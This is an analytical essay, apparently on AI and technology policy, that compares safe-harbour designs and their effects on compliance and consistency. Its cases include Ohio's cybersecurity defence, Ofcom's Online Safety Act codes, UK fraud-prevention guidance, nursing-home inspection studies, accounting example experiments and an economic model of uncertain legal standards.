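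*New and improved*, a post on a University of North Carolina law journal's site, asks whether these orders would survive another challenge. The specific measures probably would, because a judge can tell whether a company trained its staff this year. The duty to run a comprehensive programme looks more vulnerable if its wording is still as general as that of the LabMD order. Few companies are likely to bring a challenge, since most settle.

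Each new FTC order sets a rule for one company, as a binding ruling does in customs law, but the order usually comes after the FTC has accused the company of breaking the law. For other companies, the order is only an example.

### Ohio's defence for companies that follow a framework

Under Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since 2 November 2018, companies can rely in advance on an affirmative defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach. *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* (Perlov, 2019) describes the defence as the first incentive any state had offered companies to adopt strong cybersecurity practices. Ohio used existing frameworks from outside bodies instead of writing its own list of measures, and some American AI bills later used NIST's framework for AI in the same way.

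To qualify for the safe harbour in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The programme must be designed to keep the information confidential, guard against anticipated threats and prevent unauthorised access that could lead to identity theft or fraud. Its scale must reflect the company's size, complexity, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost and availability of security tools.

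The programme must also "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework, and a company can satisfy this condition in one of three ways:

- It can follow one or more of six general frameworks. They include NIST's cybersecurity framework, two sets of more detailed NIST publications and the ISO 27000 family of international standards.
- A company that is subject to certain federal laws, such as the health privacy law HIPAA, can follow the requirements of one of those laws in full.
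- It can follow the payment card industry's data security standard together with one of the general frameworks.

Frameworks change, and a safe harbour tied to an old edition would protect outdated security. Ohio gives companies one year from the publication date to conform to a revised framework. If a company relied on two frameworks, and one was revised in March 2027 and the other in September 2027, it would have until September 2028 to conform to both. The later deadline lets the company redesign its programme once instead of twice, but also lets it use the old edition of the first framework for longer.

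The defence covers only tort claims, such as negligence, that are brought under Ohio law or in an Ohio court and allege that a failure to implement reasonable security controls led to the breach. It does not cover claims for breach of contract or FTC proceedings under federal law, so a company could defeat its customers' negligence claims in Ohio and still face an FTC complaint about the same breach. It also would not cover claims over the theft of an AI model's weights, because the Act deals only with information about individuals.

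Even for personal data, the defence depends on what the programme covers. Weisbrodt's analysis for the state legislature, *Sub. S.B. 220*, gives the example of an unencrypted database with a person's address, date of birth and driving licence number, but no name. Without the name, this is not "personal information" under the Act. It may still be "restricted information", because somebody could use it to identify the person and commit fraud. A company has a defence for a breach of such data only if its programme protects both kinds of information.

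A company claiming the safe harbour must prove that it meets all the conditions. The legislature said it did not intend to create a minimum standard or to make non-participants liable, so a company outside the safe harbour faces the same negligence claim as before. Unlike an importer under customs law, it does not have to disprove negligence.

The defence in Ohio's Act is stronger than evidence of good practice. If a company proves it, a court cannot find, on the claims it covers, that the company should have done more than its industry usually did, as the court found in *The T.J. Hooper*. People whose data the company loses despite a qualifying programme therefore cannot recover damages in tort, even if the framework missed an obvious and cheap precaution.

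### How much vagueness comes back

The Act's weak point is the phrase "reasonably conforms". The section that appears to define it is circular, providing that a programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework if it "reasonably conforms" to one of those listed. The Act therefore identifies which frameworks count, but not how closely a company must follow them. The drafters added some of this looseness while revising the bill. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *S.B. 220*, which compares two versions, reports that the original required companies to "comply" with an updated framework and the later one required them to "reasonably comply".

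ZwillGen, a law firm, also objected that the frameworks differ in how demanding they are, so a company has little reason to adopt a detailed set of NIST controls when a less detailed one earns the same defence. It added that some of the listed federal laws do not always contain specific security requirements, and it expected companies to struggle to prove that they qualify. These are reasonable worries, although a small business may well need the less detailed set.

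Lawyers disagree about when the payment card standard applies. Cleveland State University's *Promoting Better Cybersecurity* tells companies that they must show conformity with both the standard and a general framework if a breach involves payment card data. ZwillGen questioned why any company would follow the payment card standard, since a general framework alone seems to be enough. The statute supports ZwillGen's reading, because it joins the three routes with "or". But a cautious retailer would probably follow both to avoid having to argue the question in court.

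Supporters can reply to the critics that the loose wording gives businesses flexibility. According to Cleveland State University's analysis, a business can fit its programme to its size, scope and resources. A strict conformity test might deny the defence to a company that applied hundreds of controls properly but was missing one record.

The Act still narrows the argument. Suppose a framework calls for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, whenever staff log in, and a company has introduced this for everyone except the users of 40 old machines in a warehouse. Under a bare duty of care, the experts could argue about any measure that might have prevented the breach. Under Ohio's Act, they would mostly argue about whether the gap on the 40 machines is small enough. They could disagree about that too, and the five factors let the company bring up its costs and resources,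 as it could in an ordinary negligence case. But they would have a written framework to refer to, unlike the two experts in Tjoflat's imaginary hearing.

It is hard to tell from Ohio's figures alone whether the Act has reduced breaches, because companies based anywhere can use the defence and any improvement would be spread across other states. Court records are also a poor guide to the defence's use, because a claimant's lawyer who sees a well-documented programme may settle for less or never sue, and then no judge rules on the defence. Companies may also value the Act mainly as a reason to write a security programme, which could reduce breaches even if nobody ever pleaded the defence.

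### Other states' versions

Other states soon followed Ohio. In 2021, Utah created a similar affirmative defence, but Connecticut protected qualifying companies only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish serious misconduct.

New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 requires every business that holds New Yorkers' private information to have reasonable safeguards. Under the Act's safe harbour, a business counts as compliant if its security programme includes reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The Act gives examples of each, introduced by "such as", including putting an employee in charge of the programme, testing key controls regularly and disposing of data the business no longer needs. The examples give companies a useful outline, but the safeguards themselves have to be "reasonable", so a business can follow the examples and still be unsure whether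 it has complied. The state's attorney general enforces the duty, and individuals cannot sue under it.

Texas passed a narrower law in 2025. It protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and only from punitive damages, so an injured customer can still claim compensation for the loss itself. To qualify, firms with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password policies and staff training, while those with 100 or more must follow a full framework such as NIST's. A shop with ten employees can check for itself whether it has a password policy, which is much easier than working out whether it "reasonably conforms" to a framework written for large organisations.

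## Two British models: online safety codes and fraud-prevention guidance

Ohio's Data Protection Act protects companies that follow frameworks written by outside bodies. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a stronger safe harbour, and Ofcom, which enforces the Act, also writes the measures companies follow to qualify. The Act covers search engines and "user-to-user services", which are websites and apps where people can come across what other users post. Section 10 requires user-to-user services to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, to manage the risk that offenders use the service, and to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it.

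"Proportionate" leaves open much the same questions as "reasonable". Ofcom answers them in codes of practice, which list recommended measures. The duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025. Separate codes on protecting children came into force on 25 July and have the same legal effect, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Protection of Children Codes come into force* (2025).

### What section 49 promises

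The safe harbour is in section 49 of the Act. A provider that takes the measures a code recommends for a duty "is to be treated as complying" with that duty. Only measures relevant to the provider and its service count, so a small forum does not have to do what the code recommends for a large social network.

Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, a chapter of the statement that accompanied the first codes in December 2024, explains how Ofcom reads the section. Ofcom accepts that it must treat a provider as compliant if the provider implements every applicable measure. It can still dispute whether the provider implemented the measures, but not whether they were enough.

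A provider can also meet its duties by other means, which the Act calls "alternative measures". It must then keep a record of what it has done, explain how this meets the duty, and have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. Ofcom must consider how far the alternatives extend across all areas of the service. This resembles "comply or explain", except that a provider whose alternatives are inadequate has breached its duty however well it documented them.

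The Act also makes the code the easier choice because some recommended measures include safeguards for free expression and privacy, and a provider that takes them counts as meeting its separate duties on those rights. A provider that uses its own methods has to work out for itself how to balance safety with those rights. In the consultation on the codes, Google and the trade body techUK worried that Ofcom would penalise companies for taking alternative measures, and Meta asked for more than one way to qualify for the safe harbour for each measure.

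### From a recommended measure to its legal effect

Measure ICU C9 recommends hash matching to detect images of child sexual abuse. Software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The measure specifies "perceptual" hash matching, which, unlike cryptographic matching, catches similar images as well as identical copies.

Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U Code*, from June 2026, applies the measure to large services at medium or high risk of hosting such images, and to high-risk services that either have more than 700,000 monthly British users or exist to store and share files. Providers of these services should scan publicly shared images and videos already on the service within a reasonable time, and check new ones before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. They should get their hashes from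 at least one organisation with expertise in identifying abuse images.

Much of the rest is a matter of judgment. The software should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Precision is the share of flagged images that are abuse images, and recall is the share of abuse images that the software flags. Suppose users upload 1,000 known abuse images among millions of others. At a strict setting, the software flags 900 of the abuse images and 100 innocent pictures, so precision and recall are both 90 per cent. At a looser setting, it flags 980 abuse images and 2,000 innocent pictures. Recall rises to 98 per cent, but precision falls to about 33 per cent.

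Ofcom lists matters for the provider to take into account, including the level of risk on the service and the importance of not reporting innocent people to the police, but does not say which setting is right. The provider must record how it struck the balance and review it at least every six months. A company in the safe harbour can therefore still face a dispute over what is "appropriate", much as an Ohio company can over whether its programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework.

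The index in the first edition of Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) links ICU C9, the hash-matching measure, to the duties in section 10(2) and (3) of the Act. It links many other measures to the same duties, such as having moderators who can review and swiftly take down illegal content. To qualify for the safe harbour, a provider therefore needs all the measures that apply to it, not hash matching alone.

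Suppose a photo forum has 600,000 monthly British users and a high risk of hosting abuse images. ICU C9, the hash-matching measure, does not apply because the forum is below the user threshold and is not a file-sharing service. If the forum follows the measures that do apply, Ofcom must treat it as compliant, even if it has never installed hash matching.

Small file-sharing services get no such exemption, and Ofcom began checking them on the day the duties took effect. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) covers the results up to April 2026. Two services, 1Fichier and Gofile, adopted perceptual hash matching after Ofcom raised concerns, and Ofcom took no further action. Ofcom also asked whether Gofile's hashes came from experts, according to its *Wojtek's compliance assurances to take measures* (Wojtek is the company behind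 Gofile). A third service, Pixeldrain, came to Ofcom's attention because two services under investigation were redirecting their users to it. Pixeldrain also adopted hash matching.

Ofcom also opened formal investigations into seven other file-sharing services. It closed six of the investigations after the services became unavailable in Britain. The seventh concerns Im.ge, an image-sharing service that failed to comply with two requests for information. In February 2026 Ofcom provisionally found that Im.ge had not carried out a proper risk assessment, and proposed to treat the service as though it had rated itself high risk. Without this power, a provider could avoid ICU C9 by rating itself low, because the measure depends on the level of risk and providers assess their own.

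Ofcom's updates mention no provider that satisfied the regulator with a method other than hash matching. This is weak evidence that alternatives would fail in general, since Ofcom had picked out services at particular risk and hash matching is an established tool for the problem. But anyone running a file-sharing service would probably conclude that adopting hash matching is the quickest way to satisfy Ofcom.

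### Did the codes become a ceiling?

The photo forum shows what worries many child-safety groups about section 49. If a list of measures is always enough, no provider has a legal reason to do more. A speaker at a UK parliamentary committee hearing complained that the incentive is "not to do the best but to do exactly what you are told".

*Annex A Volume 2 vs. Volume 4 analysis*, by the Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, compares Ofcom's risk assessment with its codes. Ofcom found that many features of online services can lead to several kinds of harm, but the measures in its codes mostly concerned taking content down after somebody had identified it as illegal. The 5Rights Foundation's joint briefing, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), similarly criticises Ofcom for not requiring companies to deal with design problems before they cause harm. It lists livestreaming,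 disappearing posts and systems that recommend children's profiles to adults.

Groups including the children's charity Barnardo's and the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images, told Ofcom that companies might withdraw protections that went beyond the code. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* calls this a possible "race to the bottom". The fear is plausible because safety staff cost money and a company could cut them without losing the safe harbour. But the prediction dates from before the duties took effect, so it doesn't show what companies did.

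Some companies disliked the safe harbour as well. Airbnb argued that if the measures were too prescriptive, a provider might adopt them to be sure of complying instead of investing in something more effective. Morse found the same behaviour among employers who use E-Verify.

Critics also blamed Ofcom's demand for evidence. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, compared Ofcom's approach to the criminal standard of proof, "beyond reasonable doubt". Several groups wanted Ofcom to recommend a measure wherever there was a suggested risk of harm, even with little evidence that the measure worked. The Online Safety Act Network also proposed a catch-all measure recommending that every provider address all the risks in its own risk assessment.

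### Ofcom's reply

Ofcom replied that Parliament had created the safe harbour and Ofcom could not remove it. The Act also requires the measures to be clear and detailed enough for providers to know what they involve in practice. Ofcom thought the catch-all measure would fail this requirement, because a provider could not tell when it had done enough about "all risks" and so could not know whether it was inside the safe harbour. Limiting the measure to proportionate steps would not help, because it would then only repeat the original standard.

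The second part of Ofcom's answer concerned proportionality. Ofcom weighs how common and serious a harm is, how well a measure works against it, what the measure costs, how it affects privacy and free expression, and what new risks it brings. It cannot do this for an unspecified measure. Ofcom also pointed out that evidence of a risk is not always evidence of how to reduce it. For example, it may know that offenders use a feature without knowing whether a particular restriction would stop them or what other effects it would have.

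This is a good argument against the catch-all but a weaker one against the wider complaint, because the Act does not require every measure to be as detailed as ICU C9. The codes already include what Ofcom calls general measures, such as setting performance targets for moderators, and outcome-based ones, such as making sure that known illegal content disappears from search results or ranks lower. Ofcom could in principle write more such measures for design problems, but it would still have to show that each was proportionate, and they would give providers less certainty.

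Ofcom amended its governance measures to cover risks that remain after a provider has followed the code. All providers should name a person accountable for managing these risks, and the most senior body at a large service should review them every year. A board may therefore have to discuss a risk that no measure addresses, but it can still decide to do nothing about it without losing the safe harbour.

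The third part of the reply was that the first codes were only a start. Parliament had given Ofcom 18 months, and waiting to complete a fuller set of measures would have delayed the basic ones, because the duties could not take effect without a code. In December 2024 Ofcom promised to consult on additions, including hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. It consulted in June 2025 and announced its decision in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), published on 18 May. Ofcom had fast-tracked the measure, but it still needed Parliament's approval, and MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026) gives autumn 2026 as the expected start. Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* would add measures for responding to crises, including a dedicated channel for law enforcement.

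The codes can therefore change, but only slowly. On this timetable, a measure Ofcom already had in mind takes effect nearly two years after Ofcom announces it. Throughout that time, a large service at high risk of intimate image abuse could keep its safe harbour without matching uploads against known images.

### Fraud: a defence without a safe harbour

The British government made the opposite choice for corporate fraud. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if somebody associated with it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or, in some cases, its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of these criteria: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Associated people include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who provides services on the organisation's behalf. Prosecutors do not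 have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud.

The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), gives the example of a salesperson on commission who misleads customers to earn more. The salesperson's main motive is personal, but the company also gains from the sales, so it may have committed the offence of failing to prevent fraud.

The company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was unreasonable to expect it to have any. It must prove this on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). An importer has a similar burden in a customs negligence case, but the company faces a criminal conviction and a fine.

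### Principles and examples

The Home Office published its guidance in November 2024, nearly ten months before the offence took effect. It groups its advice under six principles:

- top-level commitment
- risk assessment
- proportionate, risk-based prevention procedures
- due diligence on the people who act for the organisation
- communication, including training
- monitoring and review

Under each principle, the Home Office gives examples of good practice and questions to consider. It suggests that the head of ethics should have direct access to the board, and that people who did not write the fraud prevention plan should test it. For the risk assessment, it asks whether bonuses reward fraud, whether some staff work with little oversight, and whether new technologies such as AI create opportunities for fraud.

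This list closely follows the Ministry of Justice's guidance on the Bribery Act 2010, which uses the same six principles in a different order. That guidance covers the defence available to a company whose staff or agents pay bribes for its benefit, if the company had "adequate procedures". Clyde & Co's *Failure to prevent fraud guidance published by UK Government* (2024) compares the new offence with the bribery offence and a similar one on tax evasion.

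The word "adequate" in the Bribery Act was unclear, because a company that failed to stop a bribe might seem by definition to have had inadequate procedures. A House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in 2019, concluded that the word meant nothing stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances", and wanted the guidance to make this clear. The fraud offence uses "reasonable" instead, which removes that doubt but still leaves a company to work out what is reasonable for it.

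The Home Office's fraud-prevention guidance is "not intended to provide a safe harbour". Departing from the suggested procedures does not automatically make a company's own procedures unreasonable. But "even strict compliance with the guidance will not necessarily amount to having reasonable procedures" if the company faces particular risks arising from the unique facts of its business and has not addressed them.

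That last condition softens the warning. Risk assessment is one of the six principles, so a company that does it properly should find most of its unusual risks. The warning mainly affects companies that copy the examples without examining their own business. Other companies still have no guarantee, since only a court can decide whether their procedures were reasonable, but the Home Office says that courts will take adherence to the principles into account.

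Some of the "advisory" guidance is close to compulsory. The Home Office writes that it will rarely be reasonable not to have carried out any risk assessment, and that a court may find an assessment unfit if nobody has reviewed it recently enough. The customs checklist also mixes near-duties with suggestions, but the Home Office marks the difference more clearly, using "should" and "rarely" for the near-duties and "may wish to consider" for many of the suggestions.

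Complying with other regulations does not by itself give a company a defence. The Home Office gives the example of firms that issue certificates for recycled packaging under environmental regulations. Such a firm should check whether its existing controls would stop somebody from issuing a fraudulent certificate. If they would, it does not need to duplicate them, but if it has never checked, it cannot rely on its regulated status as a defence.

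Law firms have told clients not to expect a formula. Slaughter and May's *Countdown to Compliance* calls the guidance a useful starting point but not a "straightforward blueprint for implementation". The Home Office expects that later prosecutions, and settlements that suspend a prosecution on conditions, will show other companies in the same sector what measures might help. The detail would then come from cases against individual companies, as it does with the Federal Trade Commission's orders on data security.

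### When the risk is on no list

The two designs differ most when a company has a problem that the authorities did not foresee. Suppose a small video service discovers that criminals use its disappearing livestreams to recruit people for money laundering, and no measure in the code deals with this feature. The service has to include the risk in its risk assessment and make somebody accountable for managing it. Its moderators must take down illegal content they become aware of, because the takedown measure applies to every kind of illegal harm. But the service does not have to change how the livestreams work, because section 49 protects it as long as it follows the measures that apply to it, until Ofcom adds a measure that covers the feature.

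Suppose a large lender realises that its sales agents could use an AI tool to forge customers' payslips, so that more loans are approved and the lender earns more interest. The fraud guidance has no example like this, but the lender is still expected to assess the risk and either act on it or decide that no measure is reasonable. If it decides not to act, it should record the decision and the name and position of whoever authorised it. If an agent later forges a payslip, the lender will have to persuade a court that its choice was reasonable at the time. If it had never considered the risk, following every example in the guidance might not protect it from liability.

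The video service knows whether it complies, but its users depend on Ofcom to notice the problem and write a measure. The lender has a reason to act as soon as it sees the risk, but it cannot be sure that it has done enough, and it may spend money on procedures that no court would have required.

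## Whether examples make judgments more consistent

A lender whose problem is missing from the British fraud guidance has to reason from the examples it does contain. In *Regulating by Example*, Morse and Osofsky (2018) point out that American regulations are full of examples, and that companies and their advisers study them to work out what the law requires. Courts differ on whether an example is a source of law in its own right. Morse and Osofsky argue that it is. They think that, by default, the examples in a regulation should have the same legal force as the rest of its text, and people should read them by analogy, as lawyers read earlier cases.

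This claim is about regulations and is only a default, so it should not apply to a document like the customs checklist, which states that it has no legal effect. But Morse and Osofsky also observe that companies naturally treat examples as law, and a disclaimer may not change that habit much.

The ski example in the customs penalty guidelines can be used to try out the method. In that example, an importer who declares snow skis as water skis is careless because it has no reasonable basis for disagreeing with Customs. Suppose a company imports roller skis, the wheeled skis that cross-country skiers use to train on roads in summer. It declares them as snow skis, and Customs wants a different heading. The guidelines do not mention roller skis, so a reader has to decide which facts explain the result in the ski example and whether the new case shares them.

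One careful reader might conclude that the importer was careless because anyone who opened the box could tell snow skis from water skis. By that reasoning, declaring roller skis as snow skis would also be careless, since anyone could see the wheels. Another careful reader might conclude that the importer was careless because nobody could honestly argue for the water-ski heading. That reader might judge the roller-ski case differently, since people buy roller skis to train for skiing on snow, which is an argument for declaring them as snow skis.

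Morse and Osofsky would have both readers check their answers against the rest of the regulation and the statute, using the wording, the purpose or both. That may not settle the matter here, because the words "reasonable basis" favour the second reader, while the aim of making importers look at what they are importing favours the first. A drafter could help by adding a contrasting example in which an importer confuses two kinds of ski but has a reasonable basis. Readers could then compare the two examples and see which fact made the difference.

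The roller-ski readers disagree about a single importer, but people who ask for "consistency" may want any of the following:

- Consistency between assessors means that two officials who examine the same company reach the same verdict.
- Consistency between firms means that similar companies take similar precautions.
- Consistency over time means that the same conduct, in the same circumstances, gets the same verdict this year and in five years.

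Improving one of these can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Judgments can also agree without being accurate. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) uses the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Nursing-home inspectors in Australia and the United States

Few studies measure how often assessors agree, partly because government agencies fear a finding that their inspectors' verdicts are arbitrary. John and Valerie Braithwaite collected some of this evidence by comparing nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. Australia adopted 31 broad standards in 1987, after a series of scandals. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a "homelike environment". American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, most of them far more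 specific. In most states they also had to check state standards during the same visit, which brought the total to over a thousand.

The Braithwaites at first expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable. They were embarrassed enough to tell American regulators that Australia still had a lot of work to do on its guidelines.

To test the Australian system, a senior nurse inspected each of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The sample had quotas for characteristics such as size and ownership. The nurse and the team were not allowed to discuss the standards during the visit. Each side rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing ratings.

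The nurse's and the team's total scores for the homes had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, and this rose to 0.96 after they discussed their differences. On the "homelike environment" standard, which the Braithwaites had thought nobody could rate consistently, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after discussion.

The Braithwaites set these results against three earlier American studies, in each of which two teams inspected the same homes:

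| Where | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days on average | Both teams cited 8 per cent of all the deficiencies that either cited. |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25 per cent of the regulations that the first had cited. |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58 per cent of all the deficiencies that either cited. |

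The large gap between the Australian and American percentages is misleading because they measure different things. Suppose two teams check 500 rules in a home and each finds 20 violations, but only five violations appear on both lists. The Australian method also counts the rules that both teams passed as agreement, so the teams agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94 per cent. The Tennessee method gives 25 per cent, and the Wisconsin method gives 14 per cent.

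The Braithwaites partly answer this. Agreement in Australia was no higher on passes than on failures, so the Australian figures do not depend on easy passes. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes passed.

The studies also differed in timing. The Australian nurse and the government team saw the same home on the same day, so the fairest comparison is with the American study that did the same. That study found by far the most agreement of any American study, which makes the difference between the countries look smaller than the 8 per cent figure does. The Braithwaites reply that in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more problems than the first, although homes had had time to correct some of them. This suggests that the first teams missed a great deal, but a home can also get worse in a month.

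Even when both teams had found the same problem, they could disagree about whether the home had corrected it. In the New York and Massachusetts study, the teams returned after four months to check the deficiencies that both had cited. The state teams judged that the homes had corrected 96 per cent of them, and the independent teams 71 per cent.

### Why more detail led to less agreement

The Braithwaites argue that American inspectors had too many rules to check, so chance decided which ones they noticed. In the inspections they watched, a team would first agree that something was wrong and then search for a rule number to put it under. A problem could become one violation or several, depending on how hard the team searched. The team leader then marked every remaining rule as "met", often without reading it.

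One team of inspectors found food problems so serious that they had no time to examine them properly. They marked all the dietary rules as met and left the problems for a dietician, who came two weeks later and found many violations. Anyone who compared the two reports without knowing this would think that the home's food had become much worse in those two weeks.

Australian teams, by contrast, could discuss each of the 31 standards separately. They wrote down the evidence for and against the home on each one, and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. If they lacked evidence on a standard, they had to collect it. Most managers also knew how inspectors understood the standards, since 93 per cent of Australia's directors of nursing had attended a course on them.

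These discussions may explain the results as much as the broad wording does. The Braithwaites found that about half of the disagreements between the nurse and the team arose because the two had collected different information, and the rest because they had interpreted the standard differently. Better examples could help mainly with disagreements over interpretation. Examples cannot help an inspector who never spoke to the resident with the complaint, unless they also remind inspectors where to look.

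A study in Wisconsin supports the same conclusion and avoids the problem of comparing two countries. Five two-person teams of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on only 11 criteria, and their scores had a reliability of 0.78. The scores had no statistically significant relationship with the number of deficiencies government inspectors had cited in the same homes. Nine homes is a very small sample, but the reliability figure suggests that American professionals could agree about quality when they had a short list of criteria.

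Detail can also cause disagreement when it conflicts with a rule's purpose. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them, so the inspector did not cite the managers. He warned them that a colleague might. Under the Australian standards, both inspectors would have asked what was best for the residents, which was clear in this case.

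Detailed procedures were easier to game as well. The Braithwaites write that if inspectors count the residents at an activity, homes will wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. American administrators told them that a home could satisfy most inspectors with good paperwork.

The Braithwaites concede that their main conclusion "may simply not be true", because all the studies are small and have design flaws. They tested agreement only between inspectors from the same state and suspected that agreement between Australian states was poor. They also accept that inspectors may agree because none of them looks very hard. One Australian standard requires homes to let residents control their own money. Inspectors checked it by asking about the home's system and talking to residents, and they reached the same ratings. A team that audited the accounts might have found fraud and given a different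 rating. American inspectors, who had to watch staff give out medicines, often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, and Australian visits did not uncover such errors.

The study is therefore good evidence against giving assessors hundreds of separate items to rate. It is weaker evidence about illustrative measures, because the American items were binding rules and neither country tried a short list of examples under a broad duty. The effect of such a list probably depends on how assessors use it. If they read ten examples and then give one verdict on the duty, they are working much as the Australians did, but if they score each example separately, the list becomes more like the American rulebook. Outside groups that grade AI developers' safety frameworks face the same choice.

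### Accountants and the pull of an example

Accounting standards often come with examples, and researchers have run experiments on how these affect decisions. Clor-Proell and Nelson (2007), in *Accounting Standards, Implementation Guidance, and Example-Based Reasoning*, asked participants whether the company in a case should recognise an item, that is, record it as revenue or an expense in the income statement. Some read an affirmative example, in which the item qualified for this treatment, and others read a counterexample, in which it did not.

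The first experiment tested MBA students with four versions of a case. Two versions concerned revenue and two concerned an expense, and each came with either an affirmative example (an item that qualified) or a counterexample (one that did not). The students tended to treat their own case the same way as the example.

The second experiment involved more experienced practitioners and added a group that read both kinds of example. This group responded as if they had read only the affirmative one, even though comparing a case on each side of the line ought to help with the roller skis.

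Whether this makes accounts too optimistic or too cautious depends on the subject of the example. Recognising revenue early makes profits look higher, while recognising an expense early makes them look lower. If safety managers reason as accountants do, an example of a developer whose security was good enough would lead other developers to judge their own security good enough, even where their circumstances differ. This is an extrapolation from accounting, but a plausible one, because managers have an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

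Capps, Koonce and White (2017), in *Example-Based Reasoning and Fact-Weighting Guidance in Accounting Standards*, studied a possible remedy, telling readers which facts should count for more, as some accounting standards now do. *Fact-Weighting Guidance and the Biasing Effect of Examples in Accounting Standards*, a conference paper on the same remedy, reports that participants moved their judgments in the direction of the guidance but still gave too much weight to facts that resembled those in the example.

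A shift in people's answers is different from an increase in agreement among them. If half of a group of accountants would recognise a certain payment as revenue, two picked at random will agree 50 per cent of the time. If an affirmative example raises the share who would recognise it to 80 per cent, two picked at random will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for two who recognise it, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two who don't). The example has made their judgments more consistent, but if the payment does not qualify as revenue, it has also made more of them wrong.

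An example can also reduce agreement. If only 20 per cent of people would have recognised the payment without the example, and the example raises this to 50 per cent, agreement falls from 68 to 50 per cent. Clor-Proell and Nelson's result concerns which way examples move people's judgments, so it is consistent with either a rise or a fall in agreement. Testing whether an example increases agreement would also require knowing how the same people judge the same case without one.

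### How firms respond to an uncertain standard

Consistency between firms depends on what they do before anyone inspects them. A firm under a vague duty has to guess what a court will require, and Kaplow expected some firms to pay for good advice and others to guess badly. In the model in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), uncertainty can make a firm take either too much care or too little. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) develops the argument further.

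Invented numbers show how both can happen. Suppose a firm can spend $0, $10, $20 or $30 million on care, leaving expected harm to other people of $60, $35, $20 or $16 million respectively. The total cost to everyone, care plus expected harm, is lowest at $40 million, when the firm spends $20 million on care. But the firm chooses the option that minimizes its own cost, which is its spending on care plus the damages it expects to pay. That lowest cost is in bold for each legal regime below. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

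| Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Firm's cost: clear standard at 20 | Firm's cost: uncertain, chance of liability falls steeply | Firm's cost: uncertain, chance of liability falls slowly | Firm's cost: safe harbour at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 0 + 1 × 60 = 60 | 0 + 0.6 × 60 = 36 | 0 + 60 = 60 |
| 10 | 35 | 45 | 10 + 35 = 45 | 10 + 0.9 × 35 = 41.5 | 10 + 0.55 × 35 = **29.25** | **10** |
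| 20 | 20 | **40** | **20** | 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 | 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 16 | 46 | 30 | 30 + 0.1 × 16 = **31.6** | 30 + 0.45 × 16 = 37.2 | 30 |

Under a clear standard, the firm spends 20 on care and owes nothing. If it spent only 10, it would save 10 but have to pay for the full expected harm of 35.

When the chance of liability falls steeply, the firm spends 30, which is too much for society because the last 10 prevents only 4 of harm. The firm still spends that 10 because it cuts the chance of liability from 0.6 to 0.1, saving 10.4 in expected damages. Of that saving, 10 comes from being less likely to pay and only 0.4 from having less harm to pay for.

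When the chance falls slowly, the firm spends 10, which is too little. Going from 10 to 20 would prevent 15 of harm, but the firm would save only 9.25 in expected damages. It has a nearly even chance of escaping liability however much it spends, so other people get much of the benefit of its care.

In symbols, if *c* is the cost of care, *p* the chance of liability and *H* the expected harm, the firm chooses *c* to minimise

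*c* + *p*(*c*) × *H*(*c*).

A little more care lowers both *p* and *H*. Starting from the best level of care, the firm will take too much care if the fall in *p*, multiplied by *H*, is larger than the fall in *H*, multiplied by 1 − *p*, and too little if it is smaller. Calfee and Craswell also show that firms may take too much care even if a court is as likely to demand too much as too little.

The margins in the table are narrow, so two firms that differ only in their lawyers could easily spend 30 and 10 under the same law, and neither would be spending the right amount.

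A safe harbour at 10 removes this difference. Both firms would spend 10, because spending more would not lower their costs, and spending nothing would cost them 36 even if the chance of liability there were only 0.6. The firms would be perfectly consistent, but at a level of care that costs everyone 5 more than it should. A safe harbour at 20 would lead both firms to spend the right amount. A safe harbour at 30 might not produce consistency, because if the chance of liability outside it still fell slowly, a firm could ignore it, spend 10 and expect to pay 29.25 in total, which is less than 30.

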